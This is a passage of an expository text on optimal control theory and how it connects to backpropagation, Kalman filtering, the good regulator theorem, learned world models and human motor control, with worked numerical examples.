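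David Rumelhart arrived at backpropagation in 1982 by extending Widrow's single-layer rule to several layers. Geoffrey Hinton at first told him that it wouldn't work, but their 1986 paper with Ronald Williams made it famous. In a 1995 interview, Rumelhart acknowledged that the control literature of the 1960s contained examples of the method, but called the versions "independent discoveries".

The link to control is explicit in Yann LeCun's *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Propagation* of 1988. In passages that Troy (2010) copied onto a blog, LeCun wrote that optimal control had used backpropagation long before anyone proposed it for networks, and that optimal control theory had inspired his own framework. He treated the network's equations as constraints on a minimisation problem. For the two-layer chain, this means writing

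L = ½(x₂ − y)² + λ₁(w₁x₀ − x₁) + λ₂(w₂x₁ − x₂)

Setting the slope of L with respect to x₂ to zero gives λ₂ = x₂ − y, and doing the same for x₁ gives λ₁ = λ₂w₂. These are the costates from the table. *Mates of Costate* (2016) recommends this derivation as easier to follow than the usual one.

Dreyfus (1990), in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure*, argued that network researchers had rediscovered the formulas of Kelley and Bryson. Mizutani, Dreyfus and Nishio (2000) later derived backpropagation as a simplified version of those formulas. The mathematics is therefore shared beyond reasonable doubt, but there is less evidence of influence. LeCun documented the influence of optimal control on his own derivation, but the version that came into general use was Rumelhart's, and nothing in his account connects it to Kelley and Bryson's work on flight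 paths.

### What the control view adds

Many modern networks have layers that add a correction to their input instead of replacing it:

x(k+1) = x(k) + h f(x(k), w(k))

This is also how a computer approximates the differential equation x′ = f(x, w) in steps of size h. Ricky Chen and colleagues introduced neural ordinary differential equations in 2018. These networks use the differential equation itself, so they have continuous depth instead of discrete layers. A numerical solver integrates the costate equation, λ′ = −λ × ∂f/∂x, backward from the output. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, covers these networks in a chapter on optimal control, alongside Pontryagin's principle.

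The solver can recompute the states during the backward pass instead of storing them, which saves memory but can lose accuracy. If x′ = −x, for example, the state shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over ten units of time. Running the equation backward multiplies any error by the same factor, so an error of one millionth at the output becomes 0.022 at the input.

Pontryagin's principle also suggests a different way to train. After the backward pass, one could choose the weights that minimise each layer's Hamiltonian, instead of taking a small step. In the two-layer chain, the Hamiltonians are 3w₁ and 2w₂, which have no minimum. If the weights have to stay between −4 and 4, both jump to −4, the output becomes 16 and the loss rises from 0.5 to 60.5. This happens because the costates are only accurate near the current path, and the new weights produce a path far from it.

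The obvious fix is to penalise large changes in the weights. Adding 5(w₁ − 2)² and 5(w₂ − 3)² to the two Hamiltonians puts their minima at 1.7 and 2.8, where gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 had moved the weights. For ordinary networks, then, the principle mostly leads back to gradient descent. It is more useful when weights can take only a few values, such as −1 and 1, because one can compare the Hamiltonian at those values without needing its slope in w.

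Pontryagin's conditions are awkward for a system that learns from a continuous stream of data, because they fix the state at the start and the costate at the end, and a stream may have no end. In *A Unified Framework for Neural Computation and Learning Over Time*, Melacci, Guidi and colleagues (2024) set the costate to zero at the start, reverse the sign of the costate equation and run both state and costate forward in time. The result is no longer guaranteed to be optimal, but they show that the scheme still reproduces ordinary backpropagation if the updates happen in a suitable order.

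One can also treat the training procedure itself as a dynamical system. The weights are now its state, and the optimiser, the rule that changes them, is a feedback controller that acts on the measured gradient. *Training multilayer neural network based on optimal control theory* (2023) takes this view and blames much of backpropagation's slowness on its constant learning rate. Suppose the loss is ½aw², with a the curvature and η (eta) the learning rate. Gradient descent gives

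w(t+1) = (1 − ηa) w(t)

This is the room with a gain of ηa, so training settles if ηa is between 0 and 2 and diverges above that.

A network's loss has many curvatures, but training usually uses one learning rate. With curvatures of 1 and 100, the rate has to stay below 0.02 for the steep direction, which makes progress in the shallow one slow. Even at the best rate, gradient descent needs about 350 steps to shrink both errors a thousandfold. The heavy-ball method, which Boris Polyak published in 1964, adds a fraction of the previous step to the new one. The state then includes a velocity as well as a position, like the cart's, and with the best settings the same reduction takes about 60 steps. Fradkov (2020), in *Early History of Machine Learning*, notes that control theorists had known such methods since the 1960s, but that some 300 of the roughly 320 citations of Polyak's paper came in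 the preceding five years. A real network's loss is only roughly quadratic, and only near the current weights, so these calculations are only a guide to its behaviour.

### One set of weights for every example

An engineer can plan a different thrust schedule for every flight, but a network must use the same weights for every input. Suppose the two-layer chain should turn 1 into 5 and 2 into 4. With separate weights for each case, it could do both perfectly. With shared weights, the smallest total squared error comes from w₁w₂ = 2.6, which gives outputs of 2.6 and 5.2. Dreyfus restored the analogy with optimal control by joining all the training cases into one large network with an output for each case, so that a single set of actions controls them all. In practice, this means adding up the gradients over the examples.

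The optimal control calculation covers only the examples in the training set, but as Werbos pointed out, the goal is to perform well on patterns outside it. He gave the example of a network that learns to read handwritten postcodes from, say, 2,000 sample digits. A large enough network could memorise all 2,000, reach a loss of zero and still misread the next envelope. It would fully satisfy Pontryagin's conditions, because the loss is computed only on the samples. Flight engineers face a similar problem, since the real rocket never quite matches the model. But a guidance system can measure how far the rocket has strayed and correct its course, whereas a network with fixed weights gets no error signal for a new envelope, because nobody has supplied the right answer.

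For a long time, theory was poor at predicting whether trained networks would generalise. Terrence Sejnowski, who trained NETtalk, recalled being told that it had far too many weights to generalise. It generalised well, for reasons that the costate equation does not explain.

### One differentiable number

Werbos described backpropagation as a way to calculate the derivatives of "a single target quantity". The backward pass starts from the derivative of this quantity, so someone must first choose a quantity for training to reduce, and it must change smoothly with the weights.

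Early researchers had other ideas of learning. Fradkov describes how Vladimir Yakubovich, working in Leningrad in the 1960s, treated learning as satisfying a list of inequalities, one for each example. The weights changed only when an example violated its inequality. Ashby's homeostat also left its settings alone while everything was within limits, but it changed them blindly, whereas Yakubovich calculated his corrections. In Moscow, Yakov Tsypkin defined learning as minimising the average of one cost over all the data, and this view prevailed. He showed that many existing algorithms were special cases with a suitable choice of cost. Some neuroscientists later extended the idea to the brain.

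The assumption matters more when people start from a purpose and need a number to measure it than when they start from a procedure, for which Tsypkin showed that one can often find a fitting cost function. A post office cares about how many digits the network misreads. That count changes in jumps, so its slope can't guide training, and people train the network on a smoother measure, such as squared error. A network can lower its squared error and still misread more digits, just as the anti-aircraft predictor with the lower squared error never hit the plane.

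Reinforcement learning can work without a smooth reward by trying actions and estimating a gradient from the results, but the reward must still be a single number. A generative adversarial network has no single objective, because its two networks train against each other, each with its own loss, and no shared quantity has to fall.

When one network has two aims, somebody has to decide how to weight them. Suppose the first aim is for the chain's output to be 5 and the second is for it to be 8, and the cost for each is half the squared error. At an output of 6, the costates are 1 and −2. With equal weights they add up to −1, so training raises the output. If the first aim counts three times as much, the sum is +1 and training lowers the output.

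## State estimates and internal models

The regulator in the room example responds to the room's true deviation from the set point, so it needs a perfect thermometer. With an ordinary thermometer, the regulator must first estimate the state. The Kalman filter, published in 1960, does this by alternating between prediction and correction.

### Prediction and correction

Suppose draughts change the room's temperature at random, and the thermometer's readings are also slightly off at random:

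x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = x(t) + v(t)

Here w is the draught and v is the thermometer's error. Both average zero, their values at one step don't help predict those at the next, and each has a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a typical draught or error is about one degree.

For the prediction, the filter adds the latest action to the previous estimate. If the estimate was 9 and the cooler removed four degrees, the prediction is 5. For the correction, it moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading:

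estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

With K = 0.618 and a reading of 8, the estimate is 5 + 0.618 × 3 = 6.85. The number K, the Kalman gain, depends on how uncertain the prediction is compared with the thermometer. If P is the variance of the prediction's error, then

K = P/(P + 1)

The correction lowers the variance to P/(P + 1), and the next draught adds 1. The predicted variance therefore settles where

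P = P/(P + 1) + 1

which simplifies to P² = P + 1. So P is 1.618 and K is 0.618, the same numbers as for the room's regulator with r = 1.

Wiener's earlier, wartime theory of prediction assumed that the signal's statistics stay constant. Without a controller, the room breaks this assumption, because the draughts add up and the variance of its temperature grows by 1 at every step. The method in Kalman and Bucy's *New Results in Linear Filtering and Prediction Theory* (1961) needs only a starting time and the uncertainty at that time, so it also covers signals whose variance keeps growing. It gives the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. When the noise is Gaussian (follows the bell curve), this estimate is also the best under many other penalties for error, so the choice of squared error matters less in estimation than in control.

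### Kalman's duality

The match between the filter and the regulator is a case of what Kalman and Bucy call the Duality Theorem. Every linear estimation problem of this kind has a matching regulator problem, and solving one solves the other:

| Filter | Regulator |
|---|---|
| Variance of the prediction's error, P | Number P in the cost-to-go Px² |
| Variance of the draughts | Weight on discomfort |
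| Variance of the thermometer's error | Weight on effort, r |
| How the state affects the readings | How the actions affect the state |
| Calculation runs forward from the first reading | Calculation runs backward from the last step |

If the room's temperature is known exactly at the start, the filter's predicted variance is 1, then 1.5, 1.6 and 1.615. The regulator's P takes the same values, counting back from the last step. The gains also match for other values of r. A thermometer with an error variance of 10 gives a Kalman gain of 0.27, so the estimate moves slowly towards each reading, just as a weight of 10 on effort makes the regulator move the room slowly towards the set point. This duality also explains why controllability and observability mirror each other.

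Although r has the same place in both calculations, its value comes from different sources. An engineer can measure a thermometer's error variance by comparing its readings with those of a better thermometer, but the designer chooses the weight on effort.

### Separate estimation and control

The separation principle gives conditions under which, when the state is uncertain and actions have a cost, it is optimal to solve the estimation and control problems separately. In the version that Lindquist (1968) gives, one solves a control problem as if there were no noise and the state were known exactly, and then a filtering problem. The controller applies the first solution to the filter's estimate. For the room, this means u = −0.618 × estimate. The average cost per step is 2.24, compared with 1.62 if the thermometer were perfect.

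In *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) list the conditions under which an estimator and a controller can be designed separately and still be optimal together. The dynamics and measurements must be linear, the noise must be Gaussian with known variances, the cost must be quadratic, and the estimator must know every input that acts on the plant.

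Under these conditions, facts and costs can go into separate modules. Only the filter uses the noise variances, and only the regulator uses the costs. A customer who decides that fuel is too expensive can raise r without changing the filter, and an engineer can fit a better thermometer without changing the regulator.

When the cost isn't quadratic, the controller needs a measure of the estimate's uncertainty as well as the estimate itself. Suppose a cart should stop as close to a wall as it can without hitting it. Each centimetre of distance adds 1 to the cost, and hitting the wall adds 1,000. If the error in the cart's estimated position has a standard deviation of one centimetre, the cart should aim to stop about 3.5 centimetres from the wall. If the standard deviation is ten centimetres, it should aim for about 27.

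A controller can also fail when its model omits an input. Baltieri and Buckley simulated a controller that had to bring a block to rest at a chosen point on a frictionless surface. The separated design worked until an outside force missing from its model pushed the block. The estimates then became inaccurate and the block moved away from the target.

The same happens in the room if an open window cools it by one degree at every step. Without the random noise, the room settles 2.24 degrees below the target temperature, but the filter's estimate is only 1.62 degrees below it. The filter treats part of each low reading as thermometer error because its equations don't include the window's cooling effect.

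Baltieri and Buckley compare the separation principle with a common view in cognitive science that perception first estimates the state of the world and a motor system then acts on that estimate. Several theories of movement explicitly combine a Kalman filter with a linear-quadratic regulator. The mathematics supports this division only under the conditions above, and animals often meet forces they did not predict.

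### Actions that gather information

In the linear room, the predicted variance settles at 1.618 whatever the controller does, so there is no point in taking an action just to learn something. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied cases where this is not true. Around 1960, he called the problem dual control, because an action both moves the plant and gives information about it. (This has nothing to do with Kalman's duality.)

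Suppose the labels have worn off the room's dial, so that turning it by u is equally likely to change the temperature by +u or −u, in a direction that is fixed but unknown. The room is ten degrees too warm, there are no draughts, the thermometer is perfect and turning the dial carries no penalty. A controller that treats the dial's average effect as its true effect will assume the dial does nothing and leave it alone. The squared deviation will then be 100 at every step, or 1,000 over ten steps.

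Turning the dial by one degree leaves the room 9 or 11 degrees from its target, with an average squared deviation of 101. This is slightly worse for one step than the 100 from leaving the dial alone, but the controller can tell from the next reading which way the dial works and then bring the room straight to its target. The total over ten steps is 101 instead of 1,000. The separation of estimation and control fails here because the dial's unknown direction is part of the state and is multiplied by the action in the state equation, so the combined system is not linear.

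The general model for such problems is the partially observed Markov decision process, a Markov decision process in which the agent receives observations instead of the state. The agent can calculate a belief, the probability of each possible state given its past actions and observations. The belief satisfies Kalman's definition of a state because, together with future actions, it is enough to predict future observations and rewards. Bellman's equation then applies with beliefs in place of states.

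In a well-known example published by Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra in 1998, a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door brings a reward of −100, and opening the other brings a reward of 10. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time. At first, opening either door brings an average reward of −45. After one growl from the left, the probability that the tiger is there is 0.85, and opening the right door still brings −6.5 on average. After two growls from the left, the probability is 0.97, and opening the right door brings 6.7 on average.

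A designer can still keep the belief in its own module, because updating it by Bayes' rule does not require the rewards. But the controller needs the whole belief, and the rewards determine how much evidence the agent collects. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were 1,000, two growls would not be enough and the agent should listen again. Most real problems also have too many states for an exact belief, so the designer has to decide which states the approximation should represent accurately, and that depends on which mistakes lose the most reward.

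### What the good regulator theorem proves

The Kalman filter contains a model of the plant because an engineer put one there. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed that a successful regulator has to be a model. They added that the brain must therefore form models of its environment, to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently. Their proof has five premises:

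1. An event in the system and an event in the regulator together determine an outcome.
2. The system's events occur with fixed probabilities, which the regulator does not affect.
3. The regulator's rule gives the probability of each response to each event in the system.
4. The best regulators make the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. Entropy measures how widely outcomes are scattered over different possibilities, and is zero if the outcome is always the same.
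5. Among the best regulators, the theorem concerns the simplest, which responds to each event in only one way.

To prove this, suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Using one response more often and the other less often would, for at least one choice of which to increase, make the distribution of outcomes more uneven. That would lower the entropy, so the original regulator was not among the best. In a best regulator, all the responses to an event must therefore lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one response to each event leaves the outcomes unchanged and makes the regulator's response a function of the system's event. Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

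For example, suppose frost cools a room by five degrees, mild weather doesn't change its temperature and a heatwave warms it by five. A regulator keeps the room at its set point if it heats by five degrees in frost, does nothing in mild weather and cools by five in a heatwave. Its three responses correspond to the three kinds of weather, so it is a model in their sense.

A regulator that heats the room by ten degrees, five degrees or not at all, depending on the weather, also passes, because the room is always five degrees too warm and the entropy is still zero. The premises define good regulation by constancy and specify no target temperature. If the room is so well insulated that the weather has no effect, the simplest of the best regulators does nothing in any weather, and it also counts as a model.

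John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. Modelling usually means reconstructing hidden quantities from data, as the Kalman filter does, but premise 3 lets the regulator respond directly to the event. The word "every" in the title is also wrong. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between two identical heaters is just as successful, but its choice is not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby half admitted this when they called such regulators "unnecessarily complex".

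The theorem still holds under some changes to its premises. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows chance to affect the outcome as well. But *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) finds that the original premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings and that the theorem is of little direct use for neural networks.

Conant and Ashby also argued that regulators should respond to causes instead of errors. They described a cow with a sensitive temperature recorder in its brain. When a stream of ice-cold air passes the cow, the brain's temperature rises without falling first, because sensors in the skin detect the cold before the blood cools. A regulator that responds only to errors couldn't act until the brain's temperature had fallen.

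Wentworth's repair gives the regulator a reason to reconstruct hidden quantities. The regulator sees some data, must store what it needs in a limited memory, and only later learns which of many tasks it faces. If the tasks are varied enough, the smallest memory that loses nothing useful holds the probabilities of the system's possible states. In a related result, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that if an agent can reach many different goals over many steps, an approximate model of its environment can be recovered from its choices alone, though this is not guaranteed for an agent with a single simple task.

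### A model of the disturbance

Control theory has a more exact result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. It applies to controllers that remove an error completely despite a lasting disturbance and small mistakes in the engineer's figures for the plant. Such a controller must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

The open window illustrates the principle. It changes the temperature by d = −1 at every step, so its dynamics are d(t+1) = d(t). With perfect readings and a gain of 1, the controller u = −x leaves the room one degree too cold forever. Now give the controller a memory z that adds up past deviations:

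z(t+1) = z(t) + x(t)

u(t) = −x(t) − 0.25 z(t)

The deviation starts at zero, is −1, −1, −0.75, −0.5, −0.31 and −0.19 over the next six steps, and then approaches zero. The memory approaches −4, which supplies one degree of heating. Once the deviation is zero, the memory follows z(t+1) = z(t), which is also the window's equation. Engineers call this integral control, and Baltieri and Buckley found that it also made their block robust to the unknown force. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls every 24 hours, the controller would need an oscillator with the same period.

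Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out four assumptions behind a general version of the principle. First, the environment that produces the disturbance runs by itself, while the plant and the controller affect each other. Second, the controller eventually brings the system to its target states from any starting point and keeps it there. Third, once the system is in its target states, the controller's next state depends only on its own present state. Fourth, also within the target states, each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system.

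Baltieri and colleagues show that the first three assumptions are enough to make the controller a model of the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself. The fourth makes the controller a model of the environment alone, but they consider this assumption strong and hard to justify. The third often fails as well. For example, if draughts keep disturbing the room, the controller has to keep reacting even when the temperature is within the permitted range.

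Their Bayesian interpretation treats each controller state as a belief, defined as the set of all world states that can occur with it. In the room, z = −4 corresponds to the belief that the window removes one degree per step. Changes in these beliefs follow Bayes' rule, except that the beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities. While the system is on target, however, observations have no effect on them, whereas a Kalman filter's estimate changes with almost every reading. An internal model in the control theorist's sense is therefore a rather limited case of a Bayesian belief.

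### Beliefs that an observer assigns

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent internal model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, account for these cases by changing what counts as having a model. An observer chooses a good set of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state. The agent is a good regulator if this set has a non-empty subset that the system cannot leave once it is inside. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates consistently with its observations and which always imply that its goal is met.

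An ordinary thermostat illustrates this. Suppose the heater raises the temperature by one degree per step when it is on, and the room loses one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 22 degrees and on at 19, and the observer counts 19 to 22 as good. The room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees while the heater is on, and at 20, 21 or 22 while it is off. The observer can treat these two sets as the thermostat's beliefs. A reading of 20 would narrow the possibilities to one, but the thermostat has only two states, so it cannot record the exact temperature, and the theorem does not require it to.

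The theorem needs no further assumptions, and it covers an organism that regulates its own body as well as a device that regulates a room. But it also covers a doorstop, whose belief never changes because it has only one state. Virgo and colleagues call the doorstop's model trivial, and they put a detective, whose state changes with every clue, at the other extreme. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer must begin by building a model.

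The goal also depends partly on the observer, who chooses the good set. An engineer can take this set from the thermostat's specification, and a biologist can base it on a hypothesis about an animal's evolution. The theorem provides no way to decide between two observers who choose different sets for the same animal. Successful regulation is therefore not enough to show that a brain contains a model in any demanding sense, which requires evidence about what happens inside the brain.

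### Forward models in the cerebellum

Neuroscientists have looked for a forward model, a circuit that predicts the result of a motor command before sensory feedback arrives. It would perform the Kalman filter's prediction step. It would be useful because sensory feedback takes around a tenth of a second to affect a movement. In the room, if the controller acts on a reading one step old, the highest stable gain falls from 2 to 1. A gain of 1.2, which brings the room to its set point when there is no delay, then produces growing temperature swings. A controller that calculates the present temperature from the old reading and its own latest action can use the higher gain again.

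Daniel Wolpert, Zoubin Ghahramani and Michael Jordan tested this idea in 1995 by asking people to move a hand in the dark and then indicate where it was. People overestimated how far the hand had moved, and the error grew during about the first second of movement before shrinking. A Kalman filter reproduced this pattern by combining a prediction based on the motor command with sensory feedback. The prediction dominated the estimate early in the movement, and the feedback corrected it later.

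In 2007, Chris Miall and colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the cerebellum while people were moving an arm and about to reach for a target. Their reaches went wrong as if the brain had planned them from where the hand was about 140 milliseconds earlier. This is stronger evidence than good performance alone, because it links the cerebellum to an up-to-date estimate of the hand's position. It may also explain why the hands of the patients in the 1943 paper swung, since without a prediction the brain would have to rely on delayed feedback.

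The evidence is less clear about what the cerebellum calculates. Some researchers think it also contains inverse models, which map a desired result to the command that would produce it. The experiments also don't show that the brain keeps its estimate separate from its evaluation of errors, because they measured where people thought their hand was but not how much an error would matter to them.

### Learned world models and LeCun's cost module

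In machine learning, the designer can inspect the model directly. In Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, a network compresses each image into a state and learns to predict the next state and the reward for any action. A policy then trains on sequences that this world model generates. The version published in *Nature* in 2025 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Dreamer 4, released later that year, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from recordings of people playing, without practising in the game. It succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred.

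Dreamer learns its state representation partly from the error in predicting rewards, so the representation depends on the reward as well as on the facts about the environment. This can help the network represent a small object that matters for the task, but a state trained for one reward may omit information that another reward depends on.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposed a more modular design, with separate modules for perception, the world model and the cost, and an actor that searches for actions with a low predicted cost. The cost module outputs a single number and has two parts: an intrinsic cost, which the designer fixes and training cannot change, and a trainable critic, which predicts future values of the intrinsic cost.

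V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues released at Meta in 2025, uses part of this design. It learned from more than a million hours of video to predict missing parts of a scene as lists of numbers instead of pixels. The team then trained a version on about 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the effects of actions. A person gives the robot a picture of the desired result, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome is closest to that picture. In tests, the robot picked up and placed objects successfully in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. The planner minimises the distance from a goal, as a thermostat does with its set point, but the training on video did not depend on that distance.

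Such systems satisfy few of the conditions of the separation principle, and planning can exploit errors in the model. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that all have a true cost of 10, and the world model's predictions are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The predictions are correct on average, but the planner chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which will be about 6.8 when the true cost is still 10. A model that is accurate for typical actions may therefore be inaccurate for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.

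A fixed intrinsic cost must also be computed from a state that the network has learned. An engineer who wants a household robot to avoid spilling coffee must find out which numbers in that state indicate a spill, and these may change whenever the network trains further. The engineer could instead train a second network to recognise spills from labelled examples, but then the supposedly fixed cost depends on a learned component, which has its own errors.

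## Inferring costs from behaviour, with human movement as the test

An engineer who builds a planner chooses the cost it minimises, but a neuroscientist who thinks a person's arm movements minimise a cost has to infer it from the movements. Control theorists call this the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find the costs for which a given controller is the best one for a given plant.

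### A cost for the thermostat

The calculation for the room's regulator already solved one such problem. It showed that every gain between 0 and 1 is optimal for some positive weights on discomfort and effort, but that a gain of 1.2 is not optimal for any. If q is the weight on squared deviations and r the weight on squared actions, the thermostat's gain of 0.5 is optimal when q/r is 0.5. Its behaviour determines only this ratio, because doubling both weights leaves the optimal gain unchanged.

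The answer depends on which costs the observer is willing to consider. The cost (x + u)² + 2u², which penalises the temperature after the action instead of before it, also leads to a gain of 0.5. So does (u + 0.5x)², which penalises any departure from the thermostat's existing behaviour. A cost of this second kind can be written for any gain. A controller with k = 2.2 makes the room's temperature swing more and more widely, yet it is optimal for the cost (u + 2.2x)² because it keeps the total at zero.

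*When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (Kalman, 1964) excluded such costs by allowing only separate penalties on the state and on the action. For a continuous-time plant with one input, Kalman proved that a stable linear controller is optimal for some cost of this kind exactly when its feedback doesn't amplify disturbances at any frequency. For example, a cart that a controller pushes with a force of −(position) − (velocity) overshoots its target by 16 per cent and then settles. But if someone shakes the cart about once every 4.4 seconds, it swings 15 per cent further than it would with no controller, so the controller fails Kalman's test. It would pass if its gain on velocity were raised from 1 to 1.42.

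Plants that change in steps need a different criterion, which *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* gives for plants with one input. If the heater could adjust continuously, the room would never overshoot and every positive gain would be optimal for some cost function. The gain of 1.2 fails only because the controller can't correct itself until the next step.

A controller can fail Kalman's test, so calling one optimal is a substantive claim. But passing the test doesn't show that the controller represents a cost internally, since the thermostat with k = 0.5 is optimal and computes no cost.

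One way to test whether a controller uses a cost is to change the plant or the task. Suppose someone installs a heater and cooler with twice the power. For a ratio of 0.5, the best gain falls from 0.5 to 0.37. A controller that computes its gain from the cost and an accurate model of the new equipment would make this change, while the thermostat would keep its gain of 0.5. Experiments on human movement have changed both the task and the plant, with different results.

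### Errors that people leave alone

People reliably reach their goals with movements that they rarely repeat exactly. When someone aims a laser pistol, for example, the angles of the arm's joints vary a good deal from moment to moment, but mostly in combinations that leave the aim unchanged. Older theories had trouble explaining this because they assumed that the brain first plans one best path, such as the smoothest, and then corrects deviations from it. Such a controller would suppress all variation along the path, even variation that didn't affect the goal.

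In *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, Todorov and Jordan proposed instead that the brain approximates the best feedback controller for the task itself, without planning a path. Such a controller corrects only the deviations that interfere with the task.

Suppose the task is to make two forces add up to 2, and the average solution is 1 and 1. If both forces drift to 1.1, the controller should reduce both. If one drifts to 1.1 and the other to 0.9, the sum is still right and the controller should do nothing. A path-following controller would push both back to 1, which takes effort and makes the sum less accurate, because the noise in muscles grows with the size of the command. If each correction of 0.1 carries a random error of 40 per cent of its size, the sum will typically be off by about 0.06.

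For a wide class of tasks, including nonlinear ones, the best action is proportional to the slope of the optimal cost-to-go. The controller therefore ignores deviations that leave the cost-to-go unchanged, opposes those that raise it, and amplifies those that lower it. Todorov and Jordan also proved that shifting weight from the task cost to other terms, such as closeness to a planned path, generally worsens task performance.

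Todorov and Jordan's model of a hand passing through one target and stopping at another is a linear-quadratic regulator with a Kalman filter, plus noise that grows with the command. The hand is a one-kilogram point mass. Its state has ten numbers: position, velocity and force in two directions, and the coordinates of the two targets. The cost adds the squared distance from each target when the hand should be there, a penalty for not stopping at the end, and a small weight r on squared commands. Because the noise grows with the command, the separation principle fails, and the filter and the controller depend on each other. Todorov and Jordan computed them in turn until neither changed.

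*Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (Todorov and Jordan, 2002) compared people who moved a hand through five targets with people who followed much the same path through 21. With five targets, the hand's position varied little at the targets and more between them. With 21, this pattern was flatter. This is the result predicted if the brain controls only what the task requires. If the brain planned a path and followed it, the pattern of variability along the way should have been the same in both cases.

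Movements took an average of 1.52 seconds with five targets and 1.66 with 21, and faster movements are noisier. To check whether the speed difference explained the result, Todorov and Jordan built path-following controllers that reproduced the average path and speed in each condition. These controllers predicted more variability for the faster movements, but the increase was uniform along the path, without the dips at the targets.

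The same effect appeared in older data from eight people who either moved through six targets or traced smooth curves. The unevenness of the variability, measured as the difference between its highest and lowest values divided by its mean, was 2.10 for the targets and 1.43 for the curves. This was a weaker test because the average paths in the two conditions didn't match.

Todorov and Jordan adjusted the noise levels until the model's overall variability roughly matched the experiments. They kept r small because with a large r the best strategy is not to move at all. But these settings don't determine where along the path the variability falls, so the prediction could have failed. The model's timing was also close to that of people. It passed the three intermediate targets at 460, 750 and 1,050 milliseconds, compared with 400, 720 and 1,040 in the experiments.

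The theory has more trouble explaining an experiment in which a distorted display made straight reaches look curved but left the end of the reach looking right. People partly straightened the path they saw, removing about a quarter of the apparent curve. A cost that depends only on the end point seems to give them no reason to do so. Todorov and Jordan reply that the nervous system may interpret the distortion as a force on the arm and adapt to it. They had found two such forces that would produce roughly the observed result, but they admit that the proper interpretation is far from clear. Their explanation is possible, but it preserves the cost function by changing the assumption about what people believe about the plant.

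### The measured penalty for a miss

Todorov and Jordan squared the errors in their cost, as control theorists had done since the 1940s. Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert asked in 2004 whether people do the same. They had people try to hit a target and controlled how the errors scattered around the aim, in particular how lopsided the scatter was.

When shots scatter lopsidedly, a person's aim reveals which penalty they are minimising, because different penalties call for different aims. Suppose four shots in five land one centimetre to the left of the aim and the fifth lands four centimetres to the right. To minimise the average squared error, the person should aim at the target, since the misses then average to zero. To minimise the average size of the error, they should aim one centimetre to the right of the target, which puts four shots on the target and the fifth five centimetres away.

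Körding and Wolpert used the way people shifted their aim to infer a penalty that grows roughly with the square of the error when errors are small and more slowly when they are large. People therefore give a single large miss less weight than a squared cost would. Todorov accepts that the costs relevant to behaviour are probably not quadratic throughout, and adds that muscles and limbs aren't linear. He keeps quadratic costs because they are efficient to compute with.

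The measurement is a solution to an inverse problem. It depends on the assumption that people know how the shots scatter and choose the aim that minimises their expected penalty. If people were instead slow to notice rare misses, their aim would shift in the same direction.

### Habits that outlast a change in the muscles

De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2012) changed the plant instead of the task in *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal*, and the evidence looked different. They recorded the electrical activity of people's wrist muscles, and a computer calculated in real time the force those muscles would produce. By altering the calculation, they could give someone a virtual wrist in which one muscle had no effect. *Are muscle synergies useful for neural control?*, which reanalyses the first of these experiments, describes six men aged 23 to 38 who pushed towards 16 targets with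 their right hands held in a fixed device.

Suppose two equally strong muscles pull in the same direction, and effort is the sum of their squared activity. Optimal control predicts that to produce a force of 10, each should supply 5, for an effort of 50. If one muscle stops producing force, the other should supply all 10 and the useless one should rest, for an effort of 100. Someone who keeps the old pattern and scales it up until the force is right will activate both muscles at 10, for an effort of 200.

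De Rugy and colleagues used a computer to simulate wrist forces from people's muscle activity. When the computer simulated paralysis of one muscle, people increased the activity of all their wrist muscles, not just the useful ones. When it instead made the force of one muscle unusually noisy, people kept using that muscle along with the others, although leaving it out would have made them more accurate. People normally use different muscle patterns when the forearm is turned, but when the virtual forearm's posture differed from the real one's, the pattern mostly followed the real posture.

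Gerald Loeb argued in *Optimal isn't good enough* (2012), and in more detail in his review *Learning to Use Muscles* (2021), that people move by habit, without computing the best muscle pattern for the present task. On his account, infants find muscle patterns by trial and error, keep those that work well enough, and later recall them and interpolate between them. Training or disability can reshape these habits. Ashby's homeostat similarly kept the first setting that held its variables within limits.

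The two bodies of evidence conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Todorov and Jordan tested where the hand goes, while de Rugy and colleagues tested which muscles move it. A controller that corrects only the errors that affect the task can still use muscles in habitual combinations.

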